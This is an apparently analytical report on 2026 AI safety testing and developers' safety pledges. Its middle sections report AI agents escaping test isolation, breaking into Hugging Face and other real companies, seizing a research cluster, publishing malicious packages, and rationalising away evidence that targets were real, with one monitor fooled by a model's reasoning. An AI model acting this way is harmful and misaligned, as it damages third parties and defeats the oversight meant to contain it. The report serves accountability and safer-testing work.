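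thezvi welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessments are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also regarded the terms as a retreat. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, so they may not be neutral, but they had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and knew what evaluators had asked for. OpenAI itself noted that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment than the one it agreed to.

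OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, with more embedded work to follow, and says they support its commitments under the White House accord. The accord requires an outside assessment of a company's controls but does not mention employee-like access, so the agreements could satisfy it without fulfilling Altman's pledge. In thezvi's reading, none of the four evaluators is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

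## How to test dangerous abilities without causing harm

Evaluators can only find out whether a model can break into a well-defended computer system by letting it try. A strong test gives the model tools, many attempts and few reasons to refuse, so the test is dangerous if the model can reach real systems. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests.

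OpenAI said in July that it runs hacking tests without the classifiers that normally block hacking, because it wants to estimate a model's maximum ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that these tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Even a model that rarely oversteps a test's limits will therefore probably do so at some point.

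### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, and some looked for test answers in the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

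The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, but it found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports.

OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. The company used monitors to read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

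In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet. Security staff made repairs after an outage in early July, but the leaders in charge did not know about the messages, and the evaluations resumed. Within days, agents broke into Hugging Face. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier and that executives had pushed for faster testing.

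OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation of its tests and extended its monitoring to them. It also paused some training, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the agents' behaviour.

### One contractor, three developers

The breaches by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models had a simpler cause. All happened in tests run or built by Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra. Irregular's test environment should have been offline, but a setup mistake left it open to the internet. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve finding a hidden piece of information in a fictional organisation's systems.

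Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It missed a fourth, from January, which it found in August. Anthropic disclosed that case in September, after a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as severe. The four cases differed in how much harm the models did:

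- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model got into a security company's database as a result.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
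- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it found signs of internet access. Before resuming them, it moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and added a live monitor. It has also given METR wide access to investigate the four cases, initially for eight weeks.

Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. Its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to CTV News. Meta did not name the company. It promised a full retrospective (Fortune, 2026). The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta with concerns about Meta's containment, its live detection of unusual behaviour and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

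Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). It said it had contacted the companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process. Google saw no need for a public announcement because the model had stopped itself and the safety checks had worked as intended (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*).

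That is a weak reason for silence, because Gemini stopped only after it had entered real systems, and a model that stops once may not stop again. When Anthropic reran its research model from earlier points in the transcript, the model kept attacking most of the time.

Irregular says it has fixed all known problems. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side was unclear about what the other expected. Relying on a small pool of specialist evaluators has a drawback, because one contractor's mistakes can affect several developers.

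### What safe testing requires

Checking the network before each run would probably have prevented the breaches in Irregular's tests, but it would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the models found unknown flaws in an environment the company had already checked. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to first have the model look for weaknesses in its test environment, offline and under close human supervision.

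Someone also has to watch the test while it runs, because a later review can reveal a breach but not prevent it. Anthropic had monitored some risky evaluations live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

A monitor is useful only if it can stop the test quickly. OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. Half an hour is a long time for an AI agent, given that 15 systems ran Mythos 5's malicious package in about an hour. Anthropic's monitor blocks the action before it happens and ends the task, which is safer but will sometimes ruin a legitimate test. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. It is also writing clearer rules on who can approve a restart, which might have helped in July.

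Affected organisations need to hear about a breach promptly so that they can replace stolen credentials and check for damage. Anthropic contacted those affected three days after it identified its first three cases, and the two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case, so a deadline for notifying organisations would help only if developers also searched their records regularly.

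The same rules have to apply to contractors and outside evaluators. Anthropic now requires organisations to follow them when testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. It asks the evaluators to run the live monitor themselves, which could keep their test questions hidden from the company. But small nonprofits may struggle to afford the extra engineering. The change also interrupted testing, because Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models until the rules were in place.

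The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI announced in August 2026.

| Requirement | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No internet by default; a check before every evaluation | More isolated environments; more controls to keep risky work off the internet; continuous tests of the boundaries |
| Live supervision | Monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network activity | Monitoring of reasoning in all tool-using evaluations of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so |
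| Stop procedure | The monitor ends the run and alerts a person | Staff pause severe cases unless they can rule out danger within 30 minutes |
| Notice to affected parties | No deadline | No deadline |
| Outside evaluators | The same practices for hacking tests with reduced safeguards | No separate rule |

Irregular is also working on best practices for secure testing, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*. Official commitments are much less specific. The Joint Commitment requires controls to stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways, but does not explain how to run a safe test. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to document their safety tests and report serious incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Incident reports can help prevent later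 breaches, but they do not protect the organisation that the model has already breached.

### Realism and containment

Real attackers can use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what they could do with a model. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access in one of its hacking tests, which it ran 122 times with agents based on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, some directed at real people and organisations, according to Euronext. The Mythos 5 agent took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic now allows internet access in outside tests of unreleased models only after working out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted limits.

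Testers can make an offline environment more realistic by filling it with plausible companies and websites. But a model that often sees convincing simulations has less reason to treat a convincing website as real. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which turned out to be false. The models often explained away evidence that their surroundings were real.

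In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, partly because the models had been misinformed. By September it had changed its mind, concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Anthropic reached this view partly by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So the model could generally interpret such evidence, but did so much less well mid-task.

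Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often.

These results support an easy change to the prompt. Anthropic now asks testers to list the permitted targets and actions, and to tell the model that it *should not* use the internet, not that it *cannot*. The instruction still applies if the network is set up incorrectly, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to dismiss signs that it is online. The UK institute's exercises with Astra also suggest that this works, since attacks outside the exercise almost stopped when the rules excluded the internet more explicitly.

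But testers cannot rely on the prompt alone. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in a real one. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript of the original incident, the monitor missed the incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing was real. The new live monitor reliably caught this behaviour.

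Difficult tasks create another conflict. Testers need them to measure strong models, but a model that cannot solve a task may look for a way around it. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks (about 22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm in advance that every task has a solution, which can be hard for problems that no person has solved. OpenAI is training its models to report broken or impossible tasks and stop.

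A safer setup may also weaken the test. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Testers could borrow some of these protections, as long as the protections don't also hide the hacking ability being measured. Helpful-only models, by contrast, can make testing more dangerous because they have fewer inhibitions. The models in Anthropic's first three cases still had their safety training, so helpful-only versions might have done more damage.

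### The European Commission's inquiries

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In late August, the Commission used its new AI Act powers to send companies around the world its first questionnaires under the act, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

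*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating the two companies. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), they had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

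The Commission also asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It received replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies.

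Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemptions cover these tests, because the Act applies to models on the market, not models that a company is still testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing. But the official argued that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

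Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as selling them. This supports the Commission, but it leaves open whether the duty covers a model that a company never intends to sell. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case because it was for internal use only. The argument is easier to make about GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part.

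If the official is right, the law applies only after containment has failed. The Commission could then penalise a developer for a breach but might have no power to require safer tests beforehand. Reading Article 55 to cover internal research would let the Commission act earlier, when developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

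## Whether developers have kept their evaluation pledges

A company breaks a promise only if it acts against it while it still stands, though critics often describe any retreat as a broken promise. A company that openly changes a promise and follows the new version has not broken it, and neither has one that keeps a promise so vague that almost nothing could violate it. Since 2023, developers have broken promises, openly changed them, and kept vague ones, and clear breaches are the hardest of these to establish.

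### The 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses external red-teaming and whether it reports its safety evaluations. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

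The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%.

Some of the weakest results were in testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk listed in the commitments. They were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models.

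These scores measure public disclosure. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator, so a company that tested thoroughly but published little would have scored badly. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence.

The scoring could also be lenient. Companies that made no audio or images generally got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. The researchers also gave credit for an action that moved towards meeting a commitment, even if the company did something else that contradicted it. The 53% is therefore not the share of promises that companies kept. The study also cannot show whether the companies did anything they would not have done without the commitments.

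The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores (about one in four), largely because the commitments were ambiguous. If careful researchers disagree that often, a company can choose a convenient interpretation without obviously being dishonest.

### Disputed breaches

Companies' own safety frameworks are more precise, so outsiders can more easily accuse a company of breaching them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases from the records of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticizes the companies but also reports their replies.

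The case against xAI is the simplest. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, the public honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act as agents, as coding models often do. The rule as Gallagher reports it has no exception for coding models, so the release looks like a breach. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

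The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is about wording. OpenAI released this coding model in February 2026 and rated it High for cybersecurity, the first of its models with that rating. Critics argued that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with this rating. OpenAI wrote near the start of its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

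OpenAI responded that the framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability. The blogger thezvi and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI was right about what it had meant, its interpretation makes the safeguards depend on something it cannot reliably measure, so a model could need them without OpenAI knowing. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but OpenAI resolved the ambiguity in its own favour, and nobody outside the company could overrule it before the release.

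On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model still applied.

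When asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run further safety tests and that these supported the decision to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that the public had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

Google's first reply is weak even if the underlying model was old, because the promise depends on how much performance improves. The UK AI Security Institute found in its hacking tests that a model can do much more when given more computing time. The second reply may be enough, because the wording Gallagher quotes commits Google to run evaluations but not to publish them. Google may therefore have kept its promise in a way that outsiders cannot check.

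Anthropic reported its own lapses in October 2024. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and taking the best. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to provide the safety buffer the policy called for. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

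Anthropic's three-day delay hardly matters, especially since the company says it used the time to improve its elicitation. Leaving out elicitation techniques is more serious, because it can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic could find and admit these lapses because its policy was specific. A developer that had promised only to test "regularly" would have had no breach to admit, so comparing developers by the number of breaches they admit would make the most specific and candid one look the worst.

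### Faster testing at OpenAI

Complaints that OpenAI rushed its tests are harder to classify as breaches, because the joint pledges it has signed set no minimum testing time. The complaints go back at least to GPT-4o in 2024. According to Windows Central, OpenAI reportedly sent invitations to that model's launch party before the safety team had run its tests.

TechBriefly (2025) reports that in April 2025, eight OpenAI employees and outside testers said they had been given "just days" to evaluate new models. They had six months to test GPT-4, and found some concerning abilities only after two. OpenAI said it was still prioritising safety through automated tools and tests of "near final" models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, but it may not help testers find an ability that takes two months of exploration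 to notice.

The New York Times published a more detailed account on 29 September 2026, available from DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

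The newspaper saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than what anonymous sources remember alone. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He accepted that the company needed to improve its security practices faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. But it has acknowledged that its monitors were not reading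 the models' reasoning during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, which would be hard to reconcile with a promise of constant oversight.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack. Other developers' models also broke into real systems, but that does not answer the charge that OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

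### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer. The company dropped this commitment in version 3.0, from February 2026. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what competitors do from the measures it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress towards them.

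Anthropic gave several reasons besides the ambiguity of its test results. The US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth, so a company that reached a dangerous threshold could not count on officials to make others follow its example. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply with them, but said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

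Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, put more weight on competition. He told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a passage quoted by Gallagher that the old policy had also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

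Karnofsky's point applies to every pledge that ties a severe consequence to a test result. The more a company stands to lose from a bad result, the stronger its reason to interpret the evidence favourably. Milder consequences might lead companies to evaluate their models more honestly, but the results would then have less effect on what the companies do. Outside evaluators could ease this problem because they would lose less from a delay than the developer would.

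thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments. But he appreciated its honesty and thought that dropping a commitment officially showed more integrity than silently breaking it later. The Future of Life Institute's panel was harsher. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommended that the company reverse it. Openness deals with thezvi's concern about integrity, but it does nothing to stop other developers from treating the retreat as permission to do the same.

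A company can also change a pledge openly at a time that suits it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it first had to apply that standard to a model. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence, and the change extended that exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic published the change and called it minor. Readers could see exactly what had changed, but they could also reasonably suspect that the company had weakened the standard just before having to meet it.

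Some revisions have made the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports. The trust must also approve the reviewers. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so critics can judge each change separately.

### Pauses that depend on competitors

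OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. One reviewer on its panel wrote that OpenAI's updated framework "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors". The same reviewer found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the promises to pause in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its own pause commitments.

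The panel objected that developers no longer have to apply their rules strictly if competitors do not apply similar ones. If every company may relax its rules when one rival does, the least careful developer sets the standard for all. The panel described this as a race to the bottom and called the changes a "moving goalpost".

Companies with conditional pledges can argue that pausing alone would achieve little. If a rival already offers a model that helps novices build a weapon, withholding a second one may not protect many people. This argument is weaker for misaligned models, because each company's model could escape control in its own way, whatever competitors have released. It also requires someone to judge whether a rival's safeguards are worse, and a company that wants to relax its own rules is poorly placed to do that.

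In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But the institute reports that they would do so only if several well-resourced companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms. Neither company committed to going first or defined what would trigger or end a pause, so these pledges are almost impossible to break.

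OpenAI has tightened its rules in some respects since the Hugging Face attack. It began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said staff could not proceed with the affected training runs until the runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

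A company also needs people to carry out its framework. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What has made promises hold or fail

Publicity seems to have had the most visible effect. In September 2026, after criticism that it had been slow to disclose incidents, OpenAI introduced rules for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. It also revealed six earlier incidents, one from October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The new rules allow OpenAI to disclose an incident before finishing its investigation. But its senior safety and alignment leaders decide which reports need further investigation, so the public still depends on the company's judgement.

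The best evidence that a bad test result can stop a release also comes from that month. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites this as an example of holding back a model when more time is needed to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI had also paused some training unilaterally, although its framework lets it take competitors' behaviour into account.

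OpenAI made these decisions under intense public scrutiny, so they do not show what it would do with less scrutiny. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1. A company might be less willing to hold back a model for a year while a competitor sold a similar one.

Competition has mostly made the pledges harder to keep. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard scaling policies that became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not accept commitments that reduce their returns. Kaplan's explanation of version 3.0 fits this prediction fairly well, although Anthropic still pays for safeguards that no law requires.

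If a law makes a company's promises binding, the company may respond by promising less. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic's more detailed promises therefore remained voluntary. Gallagher also doubts that the law's fines are large enough to deter companies of Anthropic's size.

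California's suit against OpenAI instead relies on laws against public nuisances and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If it succeeds, companies will have to be more careful about general assurances that their testing is safe, even where no framework sets out the details. They may decide it is safest to say less about their testing.

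Failures are easy to spot when a pledge names a deadline. At the Seoul summit, xAI agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft that month that consisted largely of placeholders, and released a more complete version six months late. The companies that signed the Joint Commitment could likewise meet their December 2026 deadlines with a roadmap that contains little. A deadline can also reduce the quality of a test, which is why Anthropic extended its evaluation interval from three months to six after its late tests in 2024.

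Outside verification could have settled some of the disputes. An evaluator with access to Google's records could have checked which model Deep Think was running on and what tests Google had done. But Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the framework is easy to comply with.

Developers can also fall short of their promises about verification itself. For example, thezvi argued that OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He could make that case because the promise was specific. The same agreements would have fully met a promise of only "independent assessment".
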